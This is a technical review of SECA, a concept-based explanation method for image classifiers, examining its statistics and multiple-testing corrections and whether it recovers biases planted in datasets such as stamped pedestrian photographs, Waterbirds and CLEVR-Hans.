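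The items are parts of the network, so the researchers could switch them off. Zeroing the filters in each class's rules, about ten on average, cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard image network, from 71.6 to 45.7 per cent, while zeroing ten random filters left it at 71.4. The rules therefore pick out filters that the network's accuracy depends on, but they may not do so better than older methods. An earlier technique by Oramas and others cut accuracy to 50.5 per cent by zeroing only 5.4 filters on average. The rule-based version with the closest filter count zeroed 6.8 and cut accuracy to 55.2. On a second network, ResNet50, the older technique again reduced accuracy more than that version while zeroing fewer filters.

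These rules also don't identify what the filters respond to. One group in ResNet50 produced patches of fish along with two ambulances, and another linked artichokes, pineapples, sea anemones and bees. Someone still has to name what each group responds to, whereas SECA's annotators name the concepts before the mining starts. However, SECA's rules contain no parts of the network that an analyst could switch off, so they record associations without establishing cause.

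*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a more recent method, shows why frequent co-occurrence can mislead. It turns each internal feature into a yes/no statement, which is true for an image if the feature's activation passes a threshold set for the class. For each prediction, it also finds a small set of features that is enough to reproduce it, adding features in order of the size of their contributions until the right class scores highest. In one class of one network, a feature was active in 93.0 per cent of the images but belonged to this set in only 9.3 per cent. A rule based on co-occurrence would rate that feature highly. Part of the gap arises because each threshold equals the feature's weakest activation among the images where it belonged to the set, so a single weak case can make the statement true for many other images.

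### Why the trees overfit

SECA's third tool is the decision tree. The software finds the concept that best separates the predicted classes, divides the images by whether they have it, and repeats this within each group. Every path from the top of the tree to the bottom is a rule that can include NOT as well as AND.

On the original pedestrian photographs, one path was "NOT long AND NOT ear AND NOT background AND NOT black AND NOT road", which led to a prediction of "male" with 96 per cent accuracy. It applied to 25 of the 300 images and was correct for 24 of them. Even if the researchers had fixed the rule in advance, that result would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 80 to nearly 100 per cent, but the algorithm chose the rule because it fitted these images. The rule is also an odd explanation because it lists only concepts that nobody named in the salient regions.

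Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that the trees overfit, meaning that they fit patterns that occur in the sample only by chance. The table had 78 concepts but only 300 rows. Five levels of yes/no splits can produce 32 groups of about nine images each, and the algorithm can choose among dozens of columns at every split. Suppose a group has ten images, five from each class, and every column has five ones placed at random. A given column has only a 2 in 252 chance of separating the classes perfectly, but the chance that at least one of 78 such columns does so is about 46 per cent.

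The published trees show these symptoms. For the classifier with the planted orientation bias, "long" had an importance of 0.275, while every other listed concept, from "car" and "road" to "neck" and "ear", lay between 0.02 and 0.06. The researchers advise using only the first few levels of a tree when there are few images, and only full rules that are accurate and cover enough cases. Growing the tree on one part of the table and checking its rules on the rest would be a better safeguard, though 300 rows is not much data to split.

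### Testing many columns at once

Searching many columns causes the same problem for the chi-square tests. At a threshold of 0.05, an unrelated concept passes one time in twenty, so if none of the 78 concepts were related to the predictions, about $78 \times 0.05 = 3.9$ would still pass. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{78}$, or about 98 per cent.

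The combinations add many more tests. If 20 concepts pass the first round, they form 190 pairs, and each pair has four versions once NOT is allowed, giving 760 more columns. Tested at 0.05, 760 unrelated columns would yield 38 false positives on average. The real number is hard to predict because the columns overlap heavily. If a concept passed by luck, SECA also tests its pairs, using the same images that produced the lucky result.

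Balayn and colleagues describe no correction for this. A validation query doesn't need one, because a user who enters a single hypothesis runs a single test. Exploration does. A common remedy is Holm's method, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $j$-th with a threshold that gradually loosens:

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha}{m - j + 1}$$

The procedure stops at the first p-value that fails and rejects everything from there on. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below $\alpha$, however the columns overlap.

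Suppose the three invented concepts above have the smallest p-values among 78. The p-value for "hour" is well below its threshold of $0.05/78 = 0.00064$, so it passes. "Umbrella" fails because its p-value of 0.0013 is above $0.05/77 = 0.00065$. The procedure stops there, which also drops "bag". All three had passed the uncorrected test. Dropping "bag" is probably right, even though 48 against 30 looks like a real difference in that row alone.

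SECA's informal cut-off, a V of 0.2, happens to be nearly as strict as a formal correction for multiple testing. With 300 images, it corresponds to a chi-square of 12 and, for two classes, a p-value of 0.0005, which is small enough to survive Holm's correction for 78 tests. With the 760 pairs included, the strictest threshold would correspond to a V of about 0.23. The leading concepts in the published tables, with values of 0.4 to 0.9, would therefore remain significant after either correction. With 100 images, however, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a chi-square of 4, which barely passes the ordinary test, so the cut-off would offer almost no protection against false positives from multiple testing. An auditor with a different number of images should calculate a correction instead of copying the 0.2.

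### Testing by betting

Newer methods build the correction in. Teneggi and Sulam also question what a concept has to show before it counts as important. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, replace the p-value with a game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, as the images come in, that a concept and the network's output are related:

$$K_0 = 1, \qquad K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t)$$

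Here $v_t$ is the fraction of the wealth staked in round $t$, and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. The researchers declare the concept important once the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* explains the general idea that a large gain from bets offered at fair prices is good evidence against whoever set the prices.

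The bet must be fair when the concept and the output are unrelated, so each round compares real images with swapped ones. The round takes two images, say one with "hour" and a high male score and one without "hour" and a low male score, and exchanges their "hour" values to create two artificial cases. If the concept and the output are unrelated, the real pair and the swapped pair are equally likely, so no bettor can profit on average by telling them apart, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. If they are related, the bettor learns from earlier rounds what real pairs look like and starts to win. Staking half the wealth and winning payoffs of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.25 each time, so it would pass 20, the threshold for $\alpha = 0.05$, after 14 straight wins.

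The test can stop as soon as there is enough evidence, which happens earlier for strong concepts. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by stopping time, noting that p-values don't measure effect size. They also say that guarantees for the stopping times are still an open question. SECA already measures effect size with V, so it would gain less from this ranking than a method that only has p-values.

When testing several concepts, the procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the concepts reported. With $m$ concepts, the first concept reported needs a wealth of $m/\alpha$, the second $m/(2\alpha)$, the third $m/(3\alpha)$ and so on. For 78 concepts and $\alpha = 0.05$, these thresholds are 1,560, 780 and 520. This is more lenient than Holm's method when many concepts are real, and it suits a developer who can accept an average of one wrong lead in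 twenty.

### Does a concept add anything to the others?

SECA's chi-square test looks at one concept at a time. Teneggi and Sulam distinguish this from a stricter, conditional test. With $\hat{Y}$ for the network's output, $Z_j$ for the concept and $Z_{-j}$ for all the other concepts, the two null hypotheses are:

$$H_0^{\text{marginal}}: \hat{Y} \perp Z_j \qquad\qquad H_0^{\text{conditional}}: \hat{Y} \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j}$$

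The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Rejecting the second hypothesis requires the concept to carry information about the output that the other concepts lack. For example, a stick may be associated with the prediction "dog" but add no information once the tail and paws are known.

They tried both tests on a network trained to count coloured digits in synthetic pictures. The number of blue zeros influenced the number of green fives, which influenced the number of red threes. Blue zeros were associated with red threes only through green fives, so the conditional test rarely flagged them. But the conditional test needed more data than the marginal test, and with 100 samples it ranked an irrelevant digit above the green fives.

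The gains were small on real photographs. For each of ten animal classes, Teneggi and Sulam tested 20 attributes, ten that the animal has and ten that it lacks, and counted the ten top-ranked ones as important. Picking at random would give an F1 score of 0.50. The marginal test scored 0.65 and the conditional test 0.57. The animal's actual attributes are an imperfect reference, since a network may well rely on the absence of an attribute. Still, statistical guarantees evidently did not make the ranking match the animals very closely. The conditional test also used up to 800 samples and needed a way to generate plausible values for one concept from the others, which would be difficult with a table of 300 rows.

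The case for conditional tests is stronger where concepts overlap. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) introduces a conditional method called CUTTIE and tries it on simulated DNA sequences with 32 planted patterns. Some patterns affected the outcome, while others were only correlated with those patterns, at 0.5. With enough data, one-at-a-time tests flagged at least one of the merely correlated patterns in nearly every run, even with a Bonferroni correction, which holds every test to Holm's strictest threshold. The correction didn't prevent these errors because it guards against chance associations, and these associations were real. CUTTIE kept the rate of such errors near 5 per cent.

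CUTTIE was built for a different purpose from SECA. It tests whether concepts carry information about the true outcome, so it is meant to screen out shortcuts, whereas an auditor wants them reported. An auditor would have to replace the true outcome with the network's predictions. Overlapping candidates are a problem in both cases, and conditional tests can wrongly discard them. In the time-stamp example, "hour" and "minute" nearly always appear together, so neither adds information once the other is known. Testing each concept given all the others could drop both and leave the planted bias out of the explanation.

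CUTTIE avoids this by grouping correlated candidates into a tree before testing. It tests the whole set first, then its branches, and continues down a branch only if the test there succeeds. In a simulation with near-duplicate patterns, correlated at 0.9, it detected almost every pair with as few as 200 sequences, half of which were used to build the tree. Conditional tests of single patterns needed at least 2,000. Applied to a concept table, the same procedure could report "hour or minute" as one finding, and the developer would then have to recognize that both belong to the stamp.

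## How is a bias planted, and how is it confirmed that the model learned it?

Researchers plant a bias by altering the images in a class, by choosing which images go into the class, or by generating images from scratch. They still have to check whether the network uses the planted feature, and the thoroughness of this check varies considerably across published tests.

### Writing on the pictures

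Kim and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in the paper that introduced TCAV. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and added a one-word caption to each. In the cleanest version, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. In noisier versions, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption on a set share of the pictures, for example 30 per cent. They trained four networks at different noise levels and tested them on pictures without captions, where a network that depended on the captions should do badly.

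For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, even when the caption was always right. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the picture, and accuracy on caption-free pictures rose as the captions became less reliable. The same kind of planted bias therefore affected one class but not the other. Without the caption-free test, an explanation that correctly gave little weight to the caption on cabs would have looked wrong.

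Balayn and colleagues used the same idea for SECA, with stamps instead of captions. They worked with PA-100K, a public collection of pedestrian photographs, and trained networks to classify the pedestrians as male or female. Four of their datasets, D1 to D4, differ only in the text added to the photographs:

| Dataset | Text on photographs of women | Text on photographs of men |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | date | date and time |
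| D2 | white date | yellow date |
| D3 | date alone, or date, time and city | date and time, or date and city |
| D4 | white date, or yellow date and time | yellow date, or white date and time |

In D1 and D2, a single feature separates the classes. D3 and D4 are harder because the class depends on a combination of features. A stamp in D3 indicates a woman if it contains both a time and a city, or neither. If the variants are equally common, city names and times each appear equally often on photographs of men and women, so neither predicts the class on its own. This is a problem for SECA, which builds AND pairs only from concepts that have each passed the chi-square test. D4 avoids the problem because the colour and the time belong to the same piece of text. "Yellow-hour" is a type with an attribute, so it gets its own column from the start.

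The combinations also limit how high Cramér's V can go. Suppose half the women's photographs in D3 show both a time and a city, and none of the men's do. Even if the network follows the stamps perfectly and the annotators miss nothing, "city AND hour" reaches a V of only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. A V of 0.5 is therefore close to the maximum in D3 but mediocre in D1, where the maximum is 1.

Inserted features don't have to be text, or even objects. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. An annotator can easily name a tag, but many people would not think to mention a blur, which has no outline.

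### Pasting objects onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built the benchmark that inspired SECA's stamps. They cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them at random positions onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 pictures. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene, from the same pictures. The researchers then took parts of the pictures away and measured accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 10:

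| Network | Whole picture | Object removed | Scene replaced by grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 91.1 | 9.7 | 93.1 |
| Trained on scenes | 94.0 | 95.5 | 9.8 |

These figures show that objects matter much more to the object network than to the scene network. An explanation that gives the dog equal weight in both is wrong about at least one of them. Yang and Kim rely on this comparison because nobody can say exactly how important a feature is to a single network.

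They also planted a bias by putting a dog in every picture of a bamboo forest. When no other scene had dogs, the network recognised 97 per cent of bamboo forests with the dog and 78 per cent without it. It had evidently learned to use the dog, but could still recognise most of the forests from the rest of the picture. The dog becomes a poorer clue as dogs are added to more of the ten scene classes. Removing it lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when up to six classes had dogs, and by at most two points when seven or more did.

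The best-known dataset of pasted pictures is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created to study networks that fail on unusual cases. They cut birds out of a collection of bird photographs and placed them on new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests, and 95 per cent of the birds in each class appear on the matching kind. The test images split each class evenly between land and water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the training counts:

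| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that relies only on the background misclassifies the 240 exceptions, so training pushes it somewhat toward using the bird. Researchers also use a version without these exceptions, which *AIM* (2025) calls Waterbirds-100%, where sorting the pictures by background fits the training data as well as sorting them by bird. SECA's stamped datasets also have no exceptions.

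### Choosing which photographs to use

For D5, Balayn and colleagues planted a bias without altering any photograph, by selecting pedestrians so that every man faces the camera and every woman faces away. The pictures stay natural, but faces, necks and the backs of heads all change with the viewpoint, so no single concept is the correct answer. Some of these concepts also overlap with ordinary differences between the classes, such as hair length, which makes it hard to decide how much of an explanation to attribute to the planted bias.

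In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) built BAR (Biased Action Recognition) by selecting photographs according to their backgrounds. The dataset covers six actions: climbing, diving, fishing, racing, throwing and vaulting. Each action in the training set comes with a typical place, such as rock for climbing. The dataset is small, with 1,941 training and 654 test images according to *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022). *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) points out that nothing in the training data favours the action over the place. The same pictures and labels could equally be used for a task of recognising places.

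Balayn and colleagues didn't alter or select photographs to create the bias in SECA's fish and vehicle models. In ImageNet, sharks are nearly always in the sea, lobsters are often on plates, and anglers hold up tench in front of grass or trees. They compared a network trained on all of ImageNet with a copy trained further on only the three fish-task classes, and did the same with ambulances and moving vans. The full network has to separate 1,000 classes, so grass alone presumably doesn't help it much. With only three classes, grass is nearly enough to identify a tench. The further training should therefore make the network rely more on backgrounds, but this expectation is based on looking at the photographs and is less certain than knowing which images got which stamp.

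### Generating the pictures

Colored MNIST starts from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gives each digit its own colour in most or all of the training images. The bias covers the same pixels as the real feature, so a heatmap cannot separate the two.

CLEVR-Hans poses the same difficulty with more complex images. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, generated its scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders with graphics software. In the smaller version, images in the first class contain a large cube, which is always grey during training, and a large cylinder. Images in the second class contain a small metal cube and a small sphere, which is always metal during training. The third class has no planted bias. In the test images, the large cube's colour and the small sphere's material vary. An explanation must include an object's colour or material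 to describe the bias.

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used a synthetic dataset with known concepts. *ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) later introduced six datasets made for testing methods that extract concepts. In one of the six, each picture contains either the letter A or the letter B, which determines the class, along with a plus sign that appears in both classes. The plus sign is a decoy that carries no information about the class, so a correct explanation should give it an importance close to zero. The software that draws the pictures also records which pixels belong to each element, so a program can match an extracted concept to the nearest element without anyone judging by eye whether a cluster of fragments is the letter A.

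Image generators can now produce more natural-looking examples. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) used a customised generator based on Stable Diffusion to make Pawrious, a set of dog pictures. In the training pictures, 90 per cent of companion dogs appear on snow and 90 per cent of working dogs appear in a jungle. The researchers control the dog and the background, but a generator may add unintended differences, such as more collars on one group. Drawing letters on a plain background avoids this risk, but the pictures look nothing like photographs.

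### Why perfect training accuracy proves little

Balayn and colleagues used training accuracy to check that their networks had learned the planted biases. They argue that a network scoring close to 1.0 has probably used the bias, since the bias is easy to learn. However, a network could also score 1.0 on the stamped photographs by recognising men and women from their hair and clothes, or by memorising the photographs.

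Waterbirds shows that a network can memorise the exceptions to a planted bias. A network that used only the background would get the 240 exceptions wrong and score 95 per cent in training. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network scored 100 per cent in training, but only 60 per cent on new pictures from the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It must have memorised many of the exceptions, since it did much worse on similar new ones.

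Training accuracy can even fall as a network becomes more biased. When the researchers added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder, training accuracy fell to 97.6 per cent. Accuracy on new pictures from the worst group fell much further, to 21.3 per cent. By SECA's criterion, the network with the strong penalty would look slightly less biased, although it depended on the background far more.

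Balayn and colleagues' inference would be stronger if they had reported the training accuracy of the same network on unstamped photographs. If that were also close to 1.0, the high score on the stamped ones would not be evidence that the network had learned the stamps.

### Swapping the feature on new images

A more informative check uses new images in which the feature and the class no longer go together. For D1, one could take unseen photographs and exchange the stamps, so that women get the time and men only the date. Three idealised networks would then produce the following accuracies, in per cent:

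| What the network relies on | Training images | New images, usual stamps | New images, swapped stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stamp | about 100 | about 100 | about 0 |
| The person's appearance | about 100 | high | equally high |
| Memorised photographs | about 100 | about 50 | about 50 |

Ordinary test images can identify a network that has only memorised its training photographs, but swapped stamps are needed to tell whether a network relies on the stamp or the person. Real networks usually rely partly on each, as with the dog in the bamboo forest. Swapping the stamps is safer than removing them because every training photograph in D1 to D4 has one, and a network might respond oddly to an unstamped photograph just because it has never seen one. For D5, photographs of men from behind and women from the front would serve the same purpose as swapped stamps.

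Researchers who use Waterbirds usually report the accuracy of the worst group. If $f(x)$ is the predicted class of image $x$, $y$ is its true class and $g$ is one of the four groups, worst-group accuracy is

$$\min_{g} P\big(f(x) = y \mid x \in g\big)$$

An average over all images would hide the problem whenever the exceptions are rare.

Each planted bias also needs its own check. On CLEVR-Hans, Stammer and colleagues trained an ordinary image network that scored 99.6 per cent on images with the planted features and 70.3 per cent on images where those features varied. The drop suggests that the network had learned the biases, but the grey cube caused most of it and the metal sphere very little. An explanation that lists "grey" and leaves out "metal sphere" may therefore be correct about this network, even though the researchers planted both.

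### Adding the feature to one image

Adebayo and colleagues tested single images. They took an image without the planted feature that the network did not assign to the biased class, added the feature, and checked whether the prediction switched to that class. The share of images that switch is their spurious score. With $c$ for the feature, $j$ for the class it goes with, and $x \oplus c$ for image $x$ with the feature added,

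$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose the hospital tag is paired with the youngest patients. If adding it to 200 X-rays of older patients changes 180 predictions to "youngest", the score is 180/200, or 0.9. Everything else in each X-ray stays the same, so the tag must have caused the change. Comparing two sets of photographs is less conclusive because the sets may differ in other ways.

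The researchers counted a network as relying on a feature if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three planted features. Networks in between belong to neither group. This separates the two groups clearly but restricts the test to unusually strong shortcuts. Yang and Kim's bamboo-forest network, which used both the dog and the forest, might not have qualified.

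Pasting something onto an image also covers whatever was there before. Yang and Kim's scene network did slightly better once the objects were gone, probably because the objects had hidden parts of the scene. To rule out this effect, a tester could add a meaningless mark of the same size and see whether it also changes the predictions.

### Comparing with a control model

A low score on swapped images may also mean that the task is hard. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) reports results for a standard network trained on a version of BAR in which 1 per cent of the images went against the bias. In an unbiased test, the network recognised 85 per cent of racing pictures but only 48 per cent of throwing pictures. It may have relied more on the place to recognise throwing, or throwing may be harder to recognise. A control model trained without the planted bias would help show which explanation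 is right.

Nam and colleagues made this comparison on Colored MNIST and on a set of small photographs in which each kind of object mostly appears with its own kind of image damage. They also reversed the tasks, so that the network had to name the colour or the damage while the digit or the object served as the bias. All networks took the same unbiased tests, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Feature tied to the class | Trained on biased images | Control model |
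|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | colour | 50.3 | 96.4 |
| Name the colour | digit | 99.97 | 100.0 |
| Name the object | damage | 22.7 | 80.0 |
| Name the damage | object | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The digit and its colour go together equally often whichever of the two the network has to name, but the bias did much harm only to the network that had to name the digit. Nam and colleagues conclude that a bias does harm only if it is easier to learn than the task. They also found a sign of this during training. When a network takes the shortcut, its errors on images that fit the bias quickly disappear, while its errors on the exceptions grow at first and shrink only later. SECA's stamped datasets contain no exceptions, so the rise and fall in those errors can't be observed there.

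Nam and colleagues' result suggests that SECA's networks probably learned the biases in D1 and D2, because a stray time or a yellow date is easier to detect than a person's gender.

That is less certain for D3 and D4, which require a network to combine two features. Hair or clothing may well be an easier clue, so these two datasets most needed a separate check.

For the pedestrians' orientation, the fish and the vehicles, Balayn and colleagues compared the explanations of biased and less biased networks, assuming that the networks relied on partly different concepts. This comparison cannot confirm that a network learned the bias, because the evidence comes from the explanation method being tested.

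SECA's statistics cannot show whether the network uses the stamps either. If a network classifies nearly every stamped photograph correctly, the stamps correlate almost perfectly with its predictions, whether or not it uses them. Cramér's V will then be high as long as annotators name the stamps, which they do only where the saliency map highlights them. The map is therefore SECA's only evidence that the network used the stamps.

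## Do the explanations find the planted biases?

SECA ranked some part of the stamp first for all four stamped datasets. The table shows leading concepts reported by Balayn and colleagues. The last column gives the V each concept would have if the network followed the stamps perfectly, the annotators named every stamp, and each class were split evenly between its kinds of stamp.

| Dataset | What separates women from men | Leading concepts (Cramér's V) | V with perfect labels |
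|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | whether there is a time | hour, minute (0.93); hour AND minute (0.90) | 1 |
| D2 | the colour of the date | yellow-year (0.96); yellow (0.94); white (0.83) | 1 |
| D3 | time and city together | NOT city AND NOT minute (0.50); city AND NOT hour (0.46); city AND hour (0.45) | 0.58 |
| D4 | colour and time together | yellow-hour, yellow-minute (0.60); white-minute (0.53) | 0.58 |

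This counts as recovery only if the networks had learned the stamps. The published paper gives training accuracy, but Soilis provides better evidence by reporting accuracy on test photographs. All four networks got at least 98.98 per cent right on test photographs with the usual stamps, while a network of the same design got only 76.25 per cent right on unstamped photographs from the same collection. Hair, clothes and faces are visible in both cases, so the stamps must account for most of the difference. This also applies to D3 and D4, where the network has to combine two features.

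Balayn and colleagues write that they labelled 300 images for every task. Soilis gives 200 for the stamped datasets, with one person labelling each dataset. Nearly all the V values that appear in both works are identical, so 200 is probably right for D1 to D4. (One exception is "day AND minute" in D1, which is 0.47 in the paper and 0.63 in the thesis.)

### Stamps the map missed

SECA depends on its saliency maps, so Soilis also tested the maps by themselves. In one dataset every photograph of a woman had a coloured square in the corner, in another each had a line across the top, and in a third each was greyscale. Soilis compared SmoothGrad with LRP, which traces the class score backwards through the network, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single image. Judged by eye, the maps from all three methods highlighted the square and the line to some extent. The greyscale test proves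 little, because Soilis counted highlights on black, white and grey pixels as a success, and every pixel in a greyscale photograph is black, white or grey.

In D1, the maps often missed the date on photographs of women and instead highlighted the place where the time would have been on a photograph of a man. Soilis concluded that the network had learned to check whether a time was present, which is enough for the task. But annotators can't draw a box around a missing time, so the only concept left in the table for women was "day", with a V of 0.24. When Soilis repeated the analysis with the NOT operator, it produced "NOT hour" with a V of 0.93.

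Knowing which bias had been planted made that extra step easy to think of. Someone exploring an unfamiliar network would not have that hint, and Soilis advises against using NOT unless absence really matters, because it adds thousands of columns, most of them useless.

The thesis also clears up a contradiction between the published paper's set-up and results about which class has the times. Soilis consistently puts the times on images of men and links "hour" to the male class, which also fits the heatmaps. The paper's results paragraph almost certainly swaps the classes.

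In D2, one labelling mistake moved "white-year" down to eleventh place in the lift ranking. The annotator named it in 74 of about 100 photographs of women and, by mistake, in one photograph of a man. Its V was still 0.72, but its lift fell from the maximum of 2 to 1.97, behind "grey AND yellow" and other combinations with a perfect score. The decision tree gave "yellow" an importance of 0.92 and "white" only 0.05, because a network's prediction is nearly certain once one of the colours is known. All three tools found the colour bias, but only the V ranking placed both colours prominently.

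Balayn and colleagues add that the possibly irrelevant concepts in these lists always had a V below 0.2. They give the example of "coat" in D3, at 0.19, which they attribute to coats being next to the text. But the full lists in the thesis include higher values for such concepts. In D2, "shirt" has a V of 0.62, well above "white-month" at 0.48, and "long-hair" has 0.30. The hair may be a real secondary cue, since the network trained on unstamped photographs relies on it. The shirt is harder to justify as a cue. It may have been highlighted because the text was printed over or beside it, as with the coats, but a developer who did not know about the stamps might well have started by investigating shirts.

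### D4 worked by hand

The need to combine two features limits V in D4 just as it does in D3, so 0.60 is about as high as it can get. Suppose the sample has 100 women and 100 men, with each class split evenly:

| Stamp | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| white date | 50 | 0 |
| yellow date and time | 50 | 0 |
| yellow date | 0 | 50 |
| white date and time | 0 | 50 |

Yellow text appears on 50 women and 50 men, so "yellow" has a V of 0. A time also appears on 50 of each, so "hour" has a V of 0 as well. "Yellow-hour" appears on 50 women and no men. If it were unrelated to the class, there would be 25 of each, and the other 150 photographs would split 75 to 75. Every cell is off by 25:

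$$\chi^2 = 2 \cdot \frac{25^2}{25} + 2 \cdot \frac{25^2}{75} \approx 66.7, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{66.7}{200}} \approx 0.58$$

More generally, if annotators name a concept in a share $p$ of one class and never in the other, and the classes are equally large, then

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{p}{2 - p}}$$

The reported 0.60 for "yellow-hour" corresponds to 53 women in 100, and the 0.52 for "white-hour" to about 43 men in 100. Both counts are within the ordinary variation of a random sample, which is typically about five. The annotators therefore seem to have missed few of the times in D4, and the explanation recovered the combination about as well as it could.

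Other values in D4 are harder to explain. Every stamp includes a year, so a column recording whether each photograph contains a year would be all ones and have no association with class. Yet "year" has a V of 0.30 and "yellow-year" 0.37. Soilis attributes these low values to the year appearing in both classes, but that should make them close to zero. The most likely reason is that the maps highlighted the year more often in one class than in the other. A concept can therefore be associated with a class even when it is equally common in both.

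### A puzzle in D3

D3 has the same structure, with a city name in place of the colour. Each of the four combinations belongs to one class and should reach 0.58. The reported values, three from Balayn and colleagues and "hour AND NOT city" from Soilis, are somewhat lower:

| Concept | Women | Men | Reported V |
|---|---|---|---|
| city AND hour | 50 | 0 | 0.45 |
| NOT city AND NOT hour | 50 | 0 | 0.49 |
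| hour AND NOT city | 0 | 50 | 0.42 |
| city AND NOT hour | 0 | 50 | 0.46 |

It is unclear how SECA produced these pairs, since it is supposed to pair only concepts that pass the chi-square test, and neither "city" nor "hour" should pass. The reported values suggest that this is true of the real sample as well as the ideal one. "City AND hour" is associated with women at 0.45 and "city AND NOT hour" with men at 0.46. These associations nearly cancel out, so "city" by itself must be about equally common in both classes. With 200 images, a concept needs a V of about 0.14 to pass.

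Chance could have pushed one of the two over the threshold, but the experiment more likely skipped the filter. In the thesis, pairing is an option for building the table, and Soilis describes no test that a concept must pass first. For the ordinary pedestrian photographs, pairing gives 1,265 columns without NOT and 3,932 with it. The full list for D3 also pairs "shirt" with the absence of twelve other concepts, including "costume", "arm" and "nothing", and it is unlikely that all twelve had passed a significance test individually. "City" and "hour" are missing as single concepts from the list, which stops at a V of about 0.2.

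If that is right, an unfiltered version of SECA found the bias in D3, and the version described in the published paper would probably have missed it during exploration. Someone who already suspected the bias could still have entered "city AND hour" as a query. Dropping the filter means testing thousands of columns, which makes Holm's correction stricter. With 3,932 tests on 200 images, its strictest threshold corresponds to a V of about 0.31. The four combinations in the table are well above that, but the shirt pairs, at 0.21 to 0.25, are below it. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) link to their code and result files on a companion page and provide the images on request, so anyone who obtains the images could rerun D3 with the filter on and off.

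The D3 list also has a misleading entry. "City AND day" scores 0.45, as high as "city AND hour", and Soilis presents it as capturing the bias. But every stamp in D3 includes a day, so "city AND day" describes half the women and half the men. As with the year in D4, the association presumably comes from where the maps were bright. A reader who took the entry literally would think the network checks for a city and a day, and would be wrong about what distinguishes the photographs.

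### Back views, fish and vehicles

For D5, with men facing the camera and women facing away, SECA linked hair to women and parts of the face and neck to men. No single concept is the right answer in this case, so the comparison with a network trained on ordinary pedestrian photographs is more informative than the list itself:

| Concept | Linked to | V, ordinary photographs | V, planted orientation |
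|---|---|---|---|
| hair | women | not significant | 0.71 |
| neck | men | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| long-hair | women | 0.48 | 0.51 |

"Hair" and "neck" changed a great deal. "Long-hair" is near the top of both lists, but its V changed by only 0.03, so it is almost no evidence about the planted bias. When Soilis analysed the ordinary network several times with 300 images, the V of "long-hair" varied by more than that, from 0.48 to 0.58. The accuracy figures also suggest that the network learned the orientation, though less completely than the stamps. It got 90.46 per cent of its test photographs right, against 76.25 per cent for the ordinary network.

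The results for the fish are less clear than the published text makes them sound. Balayn and colleagues write that water, grass, trees and plates became relevant in the network with further training on the three fish classes, and that SECA did not identify these concepts for the unmodified network. Their own table contradicts this. It gives "water" a V of about 0.60 and "white-plate" 0.31 for the unmodified network:

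| Background concept | Unmodified network | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| water | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| plate | 0.31 (white plate) | 0.35 |
| grass | not listed | 0.58 |
| trees | not listed | 0.47 |

The grass and trees support the claim that further training increased the reliance on backgrounds. The plate hardly supports it, and the rise for water is about as large as the variation in "long-hair" between samples. The unmodified network also learned from photographs of sharks in the sea, so it may well use the water, and the water result there is not necessarily a false alarm. That network is at best a less biased comparison, and a developer worried about backgrounds would have had reason to investigate the water result.

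Balayn and colleagues similarly overstate the difference between two network designs. They trained no bias into either but expected them to rely on partly different features. They write that Inception-V3, the network in most of the experiments, uses shark fins and tench heads and that VGG16 does not. In Soilis's rankings, both concepts are lower for VGG16 but still on the list. A grey shark fin is 19th instead of ninth, and the tench's head is 17th instead of tenth. Seven of the top ten concepts are the same for both networks.

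The vehicle experiment provides the weakest evidence that the explanations recover planted biases. Further training on ambulances and moving vans was supposed to make the network rely on backgrounds. In the unmodified network, the leading concept was "stripe" (0.50). After further training it was "light" (0.61), followed by "blue-light" (0.53), with "cross" at 0.39. All of these are legitimate signs of an ambulance. The only obvious background concept is "road", at 0.32. SECA may have missed the background bias, or the network may never have acquired much of one. It is impossible to tell which from this experiment because nobody tested the network on, say, ambulances with unusual backgrounds.

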